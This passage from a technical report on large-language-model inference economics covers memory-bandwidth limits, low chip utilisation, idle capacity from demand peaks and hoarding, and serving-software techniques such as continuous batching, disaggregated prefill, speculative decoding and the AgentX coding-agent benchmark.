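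When the batch is large enough for that, the network becomes the limit. Elango and colleagues calculate that sending tokens between chips takes about nine times as long as the arithmetic. This is probably too pessimistic as well, because they count one weight matrix per expert, while the experts they describe have three. Counting all three would lower the ratio to about three. Even then, the arithmetic units would sit idle most of the time unless communication and arithmetic could overlap. SemiAnalysis says that spreading experts widely is practical only inside a rack with a fast internal network. Pope estimates that connections between racks are about eight times slower.

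### How far real systems fall short of the formulas

Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6, on Nvidia GPUs. The runs came from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX. On average, the formulas overestimated performance by a factor of five. Epoch AI then added three corrections and chose the values that best fitted the measurements:

- Compute-bound work runs at 65% of the peak arithmetic rate.
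- Memory-bound work runs at 30% of the peak bandwidth.
- Each step takes a further 5 milliseconds, regardless of batch size.

Epoch AI did not model the traffic between chips separately, so the 30% bandwidth figure also reflects the time that chips spend sending data to each other. It does not mean that the memory itself delivers only 30% of its rated speed. The 5 milliseconds cover message delays, the time it takes to start programs on the chips, and the waiting when some experts receive more tokens than others. All three values are averages over different set-ups, and a well-tuned system could do better.

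These corrections slow decode a great deal. With 870 users, the ideal step takes 1.3 milliseconds, so each user would receive about 770 tokens per second. At 30% of the bandwidth, the step takes 4.3 milliseconds. Fixed overhead raises that to 9.3 milliseconds, which reduces each user's rate to about 107 tokens per second. More than half of the step is overhead, during which the rack neither calculates nor reads much.

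Because memory traffic loses more of its speed than arithmetic does, the rack also needs more users before arithmetic becomes the limit. Including both efficiencies in the formula for batch time raises this crossover from about 870 users to several thousand. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, lowers it again.

These losses are smaller with large batches. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole rack, which includes speculative decoding, falls only from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second. The rack is compute-bound at the batch sizes used in this estimate, so it loses little more than the 35% gap between real and peak arithmetic speed. The factor of five comes mainly from runs with lower throughput, where memory traffic and fixed overhead dominate.

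### Why arithmetic has outgrown memory

Chip designers have found it easier to add arithmetic units than to supply them with data. Ma and Patterson of Google, in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), report that the arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The arithmetic figure is for 64-bit operations, which scientific simulations need. Language models use 16 bits or fewer, so the comparison illustrates the trend but does not measure it for inference.

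HBM is also getting more expensive. A gigabyte of capacity and a gigabyte per second of bandwidth each cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, because stacks with more layers are harder to make. The cost of ordinary memory (DDR4) fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. Prices for all kinds of memory then surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect HBM and DDR4 costs to keep diverging in the long run. The capacity of the memory chips inside the stacks is also growing more slowly. It used to take three to six years to quadruple, but the current fourfold increase, which started in 2014, will take more than ten.

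AI chips used more than 90% of all the HBM produced in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the share of the processor dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13 to 14%. If a designer has to leave either the memory or the arithmetic idle for much of the time, it makes sense to choose the arithmetic because it costs much less.

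Energy is another reason to avoid moving data. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. These values come from an old manufacturing process and ordinary memory, so they give only the order of magnitude for a modern chip with HBM.

Models have come to need less arithmetic for their size, while chips have gained arithmetic faster than memory. In *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research proposal for a new memory system, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculate that operations per token, relative to the size of the model, fell by about a factor of ten from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. For the Qwen3 model, decode needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. Over roughly the same period as the tenfold fall, the arithmetic per gigabyte of memory on Nvidia's GPUs rose 34-fold, from the V100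 to the GB200. Much of this growth probably comes from counting less precise operations on the newer chip. Yuan and Long, who use 16-bit operations throughout, find practically the same ratio for the H100 and the later B200.

It is less clear whether the gap is still widening. Ma and Patterson expect it to, but Pope told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth had stayed reasonably stable across Nvidia's last three generations. Pope's ratio accounts for weights becoming smaller, since a chip that does twice as many operations on weights half the size needs no extra bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. Yuan and Long's figures for 8-bit operations support Pope's claim, with 591 operations per byte for the H100 and 584 for the B200. But Nvidia's GB300 has 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 and the same bandwidth, so its critical value is 1,875 rather than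 1,250. Across all manufacturers' AI chips, Epoch AI finds that total bandwidth is growing by a factor of 4.1 a year and total arithmetic by 3.4. The bottleneck, which engineers call the memory wall, is therefore large but has not grown steadily in recent years.

Delays have improved even less than bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that GPU memory bandwidth grows two to three times per generation, while memory latency, the time between a request for data and its arrival, has not improved. Ma and Patterson see a similar problem in the networks of AI clusters, which engineers designed for training, where chips exchange large amounts of data. In decode, chips exchange small messages very often, so the delay of each message matters more than the network's bandwidth.

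### Why operators cannot simply enlarge the batch

Larger batches would use more of the arithmetic, but they also slow down each user. Pope estimates that a typical decode step takes about 20 milliseconds, because operators tend to fill the memory with weights and caches, and the chip must read all of it once per step. For Epoch AI's rack, reading the full 13.4 terabytes of memory would take 23 milliseconds, which would give each user about 43 tokens per second. In Epoch AI's spot checks, the large models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot ran at similar speeds, between 30 and 60 tokens per second. Epoch AI considers about 35 tokens per second the minimum for a service to feel acceptable.

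If users want text faster than this, the operator has to use smaller batches. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* shows how much this reduces throughput on GB200 chips with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, and SemiAnalysis gives two more points from the same curve. The values are interpolated between measurements. The MFU in the last column is calculated from 64 billion operations per token and a peak of 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second per chip, and excludes attention.

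| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for each chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13,143 | 8.4% |
| 64 | 8,980 | 5.7% |
| 74 | 6,866 | 4.4% |
| 99 | 1,548 | 1.0% |
| 141 | 733 | 0.5% |

Doubling the speed from 50 to 99 tokens per second cuts each chip's throughput and MFU by a factor of 8.5, although the chips, the model and the type of request stay the same. The number of simultaneous users falls from about 1,229 to 256. The proportional drop in throughput is steepest between 74 and 99 tokens per second, where a one-third increase in speed cuts the remaining throughput by more than three quarters. On AMD's MI355X, the same doubling cuts throughput by only a factor of 1.9, but from a much lower starting point, and the two chips are about equal at 99 tokens per second. An MFU of 1% can therefore result from a decision to serve customers quickly.

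The table's throughput of 13,143 tokens must include input tokens, because that many output tokens would exceed the limit of about 9,300 per chip that Epoch AI's formulas set for perfect hardware. With eight input tokens for each output token, the measured figure corresponds to about 1,460 output tokens per chip. Epoch AI's corrected estimate of 400,000 for the rack implies 5,600 per chip, nearly four times as many. Some of the difference comes from Epoch AI's assumptions, which include speculative decoding and allow speeds as low as 35 tokens per second. Epoch AI also notes that the benchmark's fastest runs used systems much smaller than a full rack. Even so, operators in 2026 probably got less out of their racks than the corrected estimate suggests.

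Some companies sell faster generation as a separate product. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel mentions coding services that charge six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. According to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), this requires no special hardware. The provider runs smaller batches, so each chip produces fewer tokens per hour at the same cost.

An operator can also gain speed by dividing a model among more chips, each of which then has fewer weights to read. Without delays in the network, this would work extremely well. Using eight times as many chips would quadruple the speed and only halve the utilisation, as Erdil notes. In practice, the chips have to combine their results about four times in every layer, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil's formula for a batch that is no larger than the balanced one is:

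step time = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (chips × bytes per second)

For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights and 80 layers on H100s, this gives 6.4 milliseconds with 8 chips, 4.2 with 26 and 6.2 with 100. The model runs fastest on about 26 chips, which deliver about 236 tokens per second to each user, and adding more chips slows it down. Even at the optimum, the chips spend more than 60% of each step waiting for the network. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Epoch AI's page on Erdil's work, adds that the attainable speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so chips with eight times the bandwidth would be about twice as fast.

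### How much of a low MFU is waste

One of the lowest published figures can be used to separate the physical limit from avoidable losses. Yuan and Long report a model FLOPs utilisation of about 0.6% for DeepSeek-R1 on a server with eight H100s, and 0.03% with a single user. They attribute this to the mismatch between GPUs and decode, and they use the same mismatch to argue for a cheaper decode chip from the company Skymizer. The 0.6% figure is for a hundred users who each receive about 6 tokens per second, so one step takes roughly 160 milliseconds.

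The memory can account for only a small part of that time. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 400 gigabytes, and eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes 15 milliseconds. If each step had taken only 15 milliseconds, the server's MFU with a hundred users would have been about 6%, or somewhat less with KV caches and communication between the chips included. Memory bandwidth therefore explains why the server could not exceed about 6%. Although the MFU alone does not reveal it, most of the remaining factor of ten must come from software or from the way the server was set up.

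Erdil considers a more typical case, in which a provider serves Llama 3 70B on eight H100s at 70 tokens per second per user, with a utilisation of 15%. By the simple formula above, the same server could deliver about 156 tokens per second to each of almost 300 users at once, with an MFU of around 80%. No real server would reach those figures, because the formula ignores the KV cache and limited network bandwidth. But the gap is large enough that the provider should look for the cause, starting with whether there are enough users to fill the batch.

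MFU also depends on which peak it is measured against. A GB200 can do about four times as many 4-bit as 16-bit operations per second, so SemiAnalysis' 8.4% at 50 tokens per second would be over 30% if measured against the chips' 16-bit peak, which is the peak Yuan and Long use for the H100. For decode, bandwidth utilisation is a better guide to what an operator could still gain, provided the systems being compared deliver text at the same speed. Epoch AI's fitted value of 30% suggests that better use of bandwidth could make memory-bound work at most about three times as fast on the same chips with the same batch. Reducing the 5 milliseconds of overhead in each step would save further time.

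## Why do chips wait for work while customers wait for chips?

Slow memory and small batches limit what a chip produces while it works, but chips also sit idle, even at companies that turn customers away. The most basic reason is that people want answers at roughly the same hours, and companies can't save unused computing capacity from the night for the next afternoon.

### Daily peaks and sudden bursts

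An operator that owns just enough chips for its busiest hour leaves at least this share of its capacity unused:

idle share = 1 − average load ÷ peak load

Suppose a service needs 100 chips for eight hours of the day, 60 for another eight and 20 at night. The average is 60, so 40% of a 100-chip fleet's capacity goes unused, yet the operator has no chips to spare during the busiest eight hours. If it keeps another 20 chips in reserve for breakdowns and unexpected demand, the unused share rises to 50%. Monitoring software may not show this unused capacity, because an operator can keep all its chips running at night and give each one a smaller batch. Busy time then stays high while throughput per chip falls.

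The Chinese technology company Alibaba has published detailed records of such demand. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on its cloud service, collected over four months. The load peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning, and the swing was especially large for a code-completion model.

Requests also bunch together within minutes. Bursts from individual customers don't cancel out, even among thousands of customers, because a few customers dominate the traffic. For one of Alibaba's general-purpose models, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90% of the requests. When one of them submits a large batch at once, the load on the whole service rises noticeably.

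Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, change this pattern. In a day of requests to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the intermediate steps were on average up to four times as long as the answers, and total output length varied more than it did for ordinary models. This makes it harder for operators to predict how long each request will occupy a chip, which is a reason to keep more chips in reserve. But Xiang and colleagues found that these requests arrived more evenly than those to ordinary models, partly because many belonged to conversations in which users typically replied after about 100 seconds.

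By themselves, longer outputs increase the number of idle chips but not the idle share, because they raise the load in the afternoon and at night by the same factor. If every answer needs five times as much work, the example service needs 500 chips in the afternoon and 100 at night, so 400 are idle at night instead of 80.

The mix of work also changes during the day. Between midnight and the afternoon, inputs to one of Alibaba's models grew 13% longer while outputs became 18% shorter. Some operators run prefill and decode on separate chips. If they keep the same split all day, one group can run short of capacity while the other sits idle.

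### Models that few people use

A cloud provider that offers hundreds of models has to keep even the unpopular ones ready. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of the 779 models on Alibaba's service received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of its 30,000 GPUs. Each of these GPUs handled fewer than 0.2 requests per second, although a well-used GPU could handle several.

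The obvious remedy is to let several models take turns on one chip, but this works less well than the low traffic suggests. Each request takes a long time, so many models have a request in progress at any moment. If requests arrive at random, the expected share is:

share of models active = 1 − e^(−requests per second × seconds per request)

In Alibaba's case, each model received 0.037 requests per second, and a request took about 17 seconds. The formula gives 46%, so about 46 out of 100 models would be active at once, even though together they received fewer than four requests per second. A system that changes models only after finishing a request therefore needs about one GPU for every two models.

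Aegaeon, Xiang and colleagues' system, can switch a GPU from one model to another in the middle of a request because the GPU generates tokens faster than people read them. Suppose three models share a GPU, each can produce a token every 25 milliseconds, and users need one every 100 milliseconds. Aegaeon runs each model for 3 seconds, long enough to generate 120 tokens. The three turns take 9 seconds and the switches between them take another 3, for a total of 12 seconds. Each user also needs 12 seconds to read 120 tokens, so nobody notices the interruption.

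Alibaba first used Aegaeon for 47 models, and the number of GPUs serving them fell from 1,192 to 213. Running different models in turn on the same GPUs probably accounts for only part of this reduction. Of the 47 models, 28 run on one GPU each and 19 on four, so a single copy of every model would need only 104 GPUs. Most of the original 1,192 must have held extra copies for busy periods and breakdowns, and models that share chips can share these reserves too.

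GPU utilisation had ranged from 13% for the least busy model to 34% for the busiest, and it rose to 48%. Even the largest of these increases is smaller than the 5.6-fold reduction in GPUs, but the earlier figures each describe a single copy and may not represent the many spare copies. If Alibaba saved 82% of the GPUs behind all its rarely used models, it would free about 15% of the whole fleet, which is a large gain but much smaller than the 82% headline figure suggests.

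Aegaeon also needs users who can tolerate some delay. In a test that required a first token within 2 seconds and further tokens every 20 milliseconds, it did no better than a simpler system that keeps two models in a GPU's memory side by side.

Slow starts are another reason why operators leave unused models running. Without Aegaeon's improvements, starting the software for a 13-billion-weight model takes up to 27 seconds, and only about 5 of those are spent loading the weights. Alibaba aims to deliver the first token within 10 seconds, so it would miss that target for the first customer after every shutdown. Xiang and colleagues cut the time to switch models to under one second, mainly by keeping the rest of the software running and storing the weights in the server's main memory.

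Larger models take longer to load. At the original loading speed of 2.8 gigabytes per second for each GPU, a server with eight GPUs would need about 22 seconds to load the 500 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model, and longer if it first had to fetch the weights from another site.

Companies that run their own private models have the same problem on a smaller scale. *LLM-Mesh* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes running some of these models on ordinary processors (CPUs) with built-in AI circuits, and letting several models share each processor. CPUs are now harder to get, which makes the idea less attractive.

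### Waiting for processors, repairs and power

An AI agent alternates between the model and its tools. While the agent waits for a test or a search, the AI chip can serve other requests, so the pause wastes capacity only if there are too few of them or if the agent's KV cache fills memory they need. The tools mostly run on CPUs, and their demand is hard to plan for. Stevens reports that, according to Elyashar of ScaleOps, one customer's agents went from using no CPUs to using 42 in less than a minute and then stopped again. Elyashar also said that agents fail for lack of resources 80% more often than conventional cloud programs. A failed agent often starts over, so the AI chip has to repeat work.

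ScaleOps sells software for this problem, but Amazon has noticed the shortage too. It has started to police how much CPU capacity its engineers waste because agents have made CPUs scarce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers*.

Alibaba's internal cluster shows how a lack of available CPUs can leave GPUs idle. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 155,410 GPUs over six months as 81 departments used them for training, inference and development. For a job that needed eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores on one machine, about 9,000 idle GPUs (28% of all idle ones) were unusable, mostly because other jobs had reserved the CPUs beside them. Those CPUs may not have been busy, since median CPU utilisation across the cluster was only 31%. Alibaba uses some of the spare CPU capacity for jobs that need no GPU, but on machines where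 such jobs dominate, median GPU activity during training is 10% lower.

Idle GPUs can also be in the wrong places. A job that needs eight GPUs on one machine cannot use two on each of four machines. The machines running a large model must connect to the same network switch. Alibaba had enough idle H20s, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, for 15 jobs of 256 GPUs each, but only four of those jobs could have had all their GPUs under one switch. Alibaba's remedy is to move running jobs closer together. In a replay of two months of data, this reduced the number of partly occupied machines by 20%. Departments had marked 40% of the tasks as too important to move, which limits the method.

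Operators must keep spare capacity for breakdowns, and small operators need proportionally more of it. If a company runs two copies of a model and each must be able to take over when the other fails, it can load them to only 50%. With ten copies, it can load each to 90% and still cover the loss of one. Large operators need this spare capacity often. In one of Meta's training clusters, a component failed every three hours.

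New chips can also wait for electricity or a building. AI developers told Albergotti in March 2026 that they might have bought too little computing, or failed to secure the power, chips or data-centre space they now needed (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*). Computing requires all three, so whatever arrives early has to wait for the rest. If a company plans to use a chip for five years, six months in storage takes up a tenth of that time.

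Monitoring software runs only on installed machines, so its utilisation figures leave out chips in storage. Operators don't publish how many chips they have in storage, so the size of this loss is unknown. The best remedy is a site that already has power. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic announced that it would take over all of Colossus 1, xAI's former cluster, from SpaceX and expected to have the capacity within a month. Its separate 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom won't begin to supply capacity until 2027.

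### Why shortages make companies hoard

When chips are scarce, a company that gives up an idle one may not get it back. Suppose ten companies each need 50 chips on a normal day and 100 on their busiest day, and the market has 800. If the busy days never coincide, the ten companies need at most 550 chips in total. But if each tries to reserve 100, eight succeed and two get nothing. The eight never use more than 450 of their 800 chips at once, and the two that missed out have good reason to order earlier next time, and perhaps to order more than they need.

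Sellers reinforce this behaviour when they demand long commitments. Aran Khanna of Archera, a company that manages cloud costs, says that AI customers now have to commit to GPUs for several years (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). A reserved server costs the same whether or not anyone uses it. An H100 server left empty over one long weekend costs almost $4,000, according to Rojas (2026, *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000*). This should encourage companies to reserve less, but paying for an idle server can still be cheaper than delaying a product because no GPUs are available.

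TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, an opinion piece by an employee of the GPU marketplace io.net, adds that companies buy GPUs partly to impress investors. It also accuses the largest AI companies of hoarding hardware they barely use, but it cites Cast AI's 5% utilisation figure, which covers cloud customers and not the fleets of OpenAI or Anthropic. Those developers do secure future supply early, but the ones Albergotti spoke to feared having too little.

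Hoarding happens even inside a single company. Alibaba's departments rent GPUs from a shared cluster, and many reserve enough for daily peaks, breakdowns and special events. To recover some of this capacity, the cluster's managers give a rebate to departments that mark GPUs as temporarily free, and cheaper jobs then use them. When a department wants its GPUs back, the cheaper job has at most 60 seconds to save its work and stop, which takes 13 seconds on average. Departments are evidently more willing to share when they are sure of getting their GPUs back. Around midnight they release up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and other jobs use about 90% of all released time.

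With these cheaper jobs, Alibaba's allocation rate is 93%, compared with 68% for high-priority jobs alone. Lending at night probably explains only a small part of this 25-percentage-point difference. If the 10,000 GPU-hours refer to a single hour, they amount to about 6% of the cluster, so most of the cheaper jobs must run on GPUs that no department had reserved.

Chips can also do little computation even when most of them are allocated. The median activity of the GPUs' processing units in online inference was 6%. Recommendation systems and other older kinds of model account for about 70% of these GPU-hours, but Li and colleagues report a similar figure, 5%, for generative models.

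### Moving work into the quiet hours

An operator can also persuade customers to send their work at a different time. In the example with 100, 60 and 20 chips, suppose a fifth of the afternoon's work moves to the night. The service then needs 80 chips in the afternoon, 60 in the middle period and 40 at night. It does the same amount of work with 80 chips instead of 100, and the idle share falls from 40% to 25%.

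Anthropic has tried both rewards and restrictions. For two weeks in March 2026, it doubled the amount that most users could do in a five-hour period, except between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. US Eastern time on weekdays (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Those hours cover the afternoon in Britain and the morning in America, which suggests that a worldwide service still has a peak because many customers in different time zones are at work at the same time.

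Anthropic also set lower limits during peak hours for individual subscribers to its programming tool, Claude Code. It removed this restriction and doubled the five-hour limits when it announced the Colossus 1 agreement, on 6 May according to *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026). By August, Anthropic was warning that capacity might be tight again, although it also extended a temporary increase in the weekly limit.

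A five-hour limit prevents short bursts, while a weekly limit restricts total use but lets people choose when to work. Vonk, a Claude Code user, starts his heavy jobs just after his weekly allowance resets. If many people did this at the same hour, the limit would create a new peak in demand. In October, Anthropic dropped the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but left their weekly allowance unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

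Work that nobody is waiting for is easier to reschedule. Customers can put large jobs, such as classifying a million documents, into a batch queue and collect the results later. *HyGen* describes a system that runs such jobs on the same machines as a chatbot. It predicts how much each additional job would slow down the chatbot and admits jobs only while the delay remains tolerable for users. Batch work can therefore run in small gaps during the day as well as at night, but the operator has to stop admitting it before the machine is full.

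Training and research can fill the remaining hours if they tolerate interruptions. At Alibaba, an interrupted job loses all the work it has done since it last saved, so the cluster's scheduler stops the jobs that would lose the least. This and related rules shortened the time to finish cheap jobs by 24%, compared with stopping jobs at random and ignoring past interruptions. Model evaluations and the generation of training data suit this arrangement because they consist of many separate tasks. A large training run doesn't fit well into an eight-hour night because it needs thousands of connected chips for weeks.

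Operators can also send requests to places with idle chips. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* tests this with SageServe, a system that forecasts traffic and then decides where to run each model and send each request. In real runs and simulations with 10 million requests across three regions, SageServe saved up to 25% of GPU-hours. Privacy rules reduce the benefit. Anthropic says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need their data to stay in their own region. If a European hospital has this requirement, its requests cannot use idle chips in America.

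### Why idle chips rarely reach other companies

Owners could rent out their unused GPUs, and companies such as io.net want to connect them with developers who need computing power. But a company with confidential data on its machines may not want strangers' programs there, and renters have to trust the owner with their data. A long rental contract may not allow the customer to sublet the GPUs. An owner who expects to need the GPUs again next week can offer only short, interruptible use, which is worth less to renters.

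Many companies with idle GPUs want models they cannot run on them. In VentureBeat's September survey, 68% of organisations using AI in production used Google Cloud or Google's Gemini models, and 41% used OpenAI. The Google figure may overstate the use of Gemini, because it would also count organisations that only rent ordinary computing from Google.

OpenAI and Google could rent these companies' idle GPUs and install their models themselves, but they would have to protect the weights on machines that someone else controls. They would also need large groups of similar chips with fast connections, which a few spare GPUs at each of a thousand companies don't provide. Colossus 1 avoided most of these problems because Anthropic took the entire site.

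## How much throughput can better serving software recover?

An operator with more requests than its chips can handle can install a better serving engine, and good ones are free. vLLM and SGLang are open source, and Nvidia and AMD offer their own engines, TensorRT-LLM and ATOM. Within months of a new model's release, updates to such engines have raised the same chip's output on that model by a factor of 2 to 100. The largest gains mostly reflect how badly the first version of the software ran, and the large AI developers probably already use most of the methods behind these updates.

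### Filling the batch

Early serving engines started a batch of requests and waited for the last one to finish before starting the next batch. Suppose a batch has sixteen requests, of which fifteen need 100 tokens and one needs 1,000. The chip runs 1,000 steps with room for sixteen requests in each, so it could produce 16,000 tokens, but it produces only 2,500. With continuous batching, a waiting request takes the place of another as soon as that one finishes. Korean researchers introduced the method in 2022 in a system named Orca.

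Engines also used to reserve enough memory for the longest text a request might reach. If an engine reserves room for 8,000 tokens and the conversation ends at 2,000, three quarters of the space stays empty. vLLM's developers addressed this in 2023 with paged memory, which divides the KV cache into small blocks and assigns them one at a time as the text grows. In the example, up to four times as many requests fit into the same memory, and the chip serves all of them each time it reads the weights. Both methods are now standard, so only a company with very old or home-made software can still gain much from them.

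### Running prefill and decode together or apart

Chunked prefill splits long inputs into pieces and processes them alongside other users' decode steps, using arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. By Epoch AI's ideal formulas for a rack of 72 GB200s, this shortens the time for a batch of 870 users from about 2,170 to 1,305 milliseconds, raising throughput by two thirds. With 100 users the gain is only about 11%, because there is little prefill to overlap.

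When requests share chips, some of them have to wait. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes an example from SemiAnalysis' benchmark of the same name, which replays recorded coding-agent sessions. SGLang was running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights, on a group of GPUs. Each GPU scheduled its own tasks, but all of them had to exchange tokens with the experts in every layer. A GPU with a stream of long inputs kept running prefill, while the others waited with half-finished answers. When SGLang's developers forced decode steps in between, output throughput rose by 141% and the longest gaps between tokens shrank by 97%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Quilici and colleagues consider anything above 5 to 10 seconds borderline for a live service, so the system was overloaded before and after the change.

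An operator can avoid the conflict by giving prefill and decode separate chips. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that, for DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia hardware, separate chips produced more tokens per GPU at almost every delivery speed. On AMD's MI355X, they helped only with large batches and slow delivery. Separation leaves the decode chips without prefill work to fill their idle arithmetic units, so the operator loses the benefit of chunked prefill but gets steadier delivery and can tune each group of chips for its own task.

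The prefill chips must also send the finished KV cache to the decode chips. For Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's calculation, the cache for 88,000 input tokens is about 3 gigabytes. Nvidia's network inside a rack could move that in about 3 milliseconds, and a network between servers could move it in 30 to 60 milliseconds. Poor software can make the transfer much slower. When TensorRT-LLM served a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, it split each cache into thousands of small pieces and set up a separate transfer for each. With only five agents at work, the slowest 1% of transfers took about 27 seconds or more. Bundling the pieces cut this to an eighth of a second without changing the data moved, according to Quilici and colleagues.

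### Reading the weights less often

In decode, an operator gains most by reading fewer bytes for each token. One way is to spread a model's experts over more chips. If 32 GPUs run DeepSeek-R1 as four copies, each GPU reads about 84 billion weights per pass, compared with about 21 billion if they all share a single copy, which also leaves each GPU more memory for users' KV caches.

Patel and colleagues compared GB200s in a rack of 72 with B200s in servers of eight. At 60 tokens per second for each user, a GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in a server. The GPUs are nearly the same, so most of the difference comes from the rack's faster network, which makes it practical to spread the model across more GPUs. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage nearly disappeared. Batches at that speed are small enough for eight GPUs, and a small batch often sends many tokens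 to one expert and none to another, which leaves some GPUs idle.

Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes. A small draft model quickly proposes the next few tokens, say three. The large model then processes all three in one pass, as if they were part of the input, and compares them with its own predictions. It keeps the proposed tokens up to the first mismatch and adds one of its own, so each pass yields between one and four tokens. Some models instead have built-in components that propose the tokens, a variant called multi-token prediction. The large model still determines every token, and Patel and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they used multi-token prediction with DeepSeek-R1.

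Epoch AI puts the gain from the best versions at about a factor of three in decode for a given batch size. Since drafting does nothing for prefill, total throughput rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. The gain also depends on idle arithmetic units, because the large model has to calculate every proposed token, including those it rejects. Suppose it checks four positions in each pass and keeps three tokens on average. Memory traffic then falls to a third, while the arithmetic for decode rises by a third. Applied to Epoch AI's ideal formula for chunked prefill, these assumptions give the following times:

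| Users in the batch | Time without drafting (ms) | Time with drafting (ms) | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 | 306 | × 3.0 |
| 400 | 1,069 | 667 | × 1.6 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 1,450 | × 0.9 |

With 100 users, the rack spends most of its time on memory traffic and can check the proposals without taking longer. With 870 users, its arithmetic units are fully occupied, so checking tokens that are then rejected delays everyone, and the operator should switch drafting off. Real racks reach this point at a higher number of users. With Epoch AI's corrections for real hardware, drafting still raises throughput by a factor of about 2.4 at 870 users, partly because fewer passes mean less fixed overhead.

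In a mixture-of-experts model, the proposed tokens may need different experts, so with very few users the chip has to read more weights to check them. Patel and colleagues note that this can cancel much of the saving. In a large batch it hardly matters, because the chips read nearly all the experts anyway.

Patel and colleagues report that multi-token prediction cut the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, a factor of 4.4. The saving can exceed a factor of three if the comparison holds each user's speed constant, because drafting makes every user's text arrive faster and the operator can trade that speed for a larger batch.

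Lower-precision numbers relieve more than one bottleneck, but they reduce accuracy. Converting weights from 8 bits to 4 halves the bytes the chip has to read and leaves more room for KV caches, and recent Nvidia chips do 4-bit arithmetic at least twice as fast. DeepSeek-R1 scored very slightly worse with 4 bits than with 8 in Patel and colleagues' test, but the test uses school mathematics problems, which are so easy for current models that the scores reveal little. Patel and colleagues warn that users can notice a decline that such tests miss. In November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) still treated Nvidia's 4-bit results as faster but less accurate than 8-bit ones. An operator who already uses 4 bits can gain little more this way.

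### From chats to coding agents

Most of the tests so far used 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which is a reasonable stand-in for a long question to a chatbot. A coding agent reads files and runs commands, calling the model again after each step with the whole history. At OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, programming rose from 11% to about 50% of queries within a year, according to Nvidia. OpenRouter's customers are probably more technical than the average user, but Quilici and colleagues also report that OpenAI's business customers spent more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026, and that agents now dominate inference traffic.

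They designed AgentX because tests with unrelated questions cannot show how well a system handles such work. SemiAnalysis' staff sent their agents' requests through a program that recorded more than 8,000 sessions and 610 billion tokens, at a cost of over $3 million. AgentX uses 393 of these sessions, all from Anthropic's Claude Code. The published data leave out the original text to protect privacy, but include the length and timing of each request and a code for every block of 64 tokens. Matching codes show where two requests begin with the same text. A replay program fills the blocks with artificial code and sends the requests to the system under test with roughly the original pauses. It starts each session partway through, so the system's cache is already filled when the measurement begins.

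The team ran the benchmark on more than 1,000 chips of nine types from Nvidia and AMD and published the results in August 2026. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, or 213 input tokens for every output token, compared with eight in the older test. One request in ten had more than 272,000 input tokens. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* gives medians of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens across all the recorded sessions. These medians probably differ from those in the runs because models divide text into tokens differently and each run completes its own mix of requests.

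The agent's tools usually finish quickly. The median pause between two calls was 3.84 seconds, and only about a tenth of the pauses lasted longer than a minute. In 44% of the sessions the agent also started subagents, which work on part of the task with their own history. A serving engine therefore has to keep many long histories ready for use within seconds and handle bursts of new ones.

AgentX is more realistic than the older tests, but it represents heavy users at one research firm. It excludes sessions with fewer than 20 requests, which probably makes the cache look more useful than it is for casual users. It also starts every replayed session with a unique marker, so sessions can't share a cache. This makes the cache look less useful than it is in practice, where thousands of Claude Code users start with the same long instructions and a provider can store them once for everybody.

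### Reusing text the model has already read

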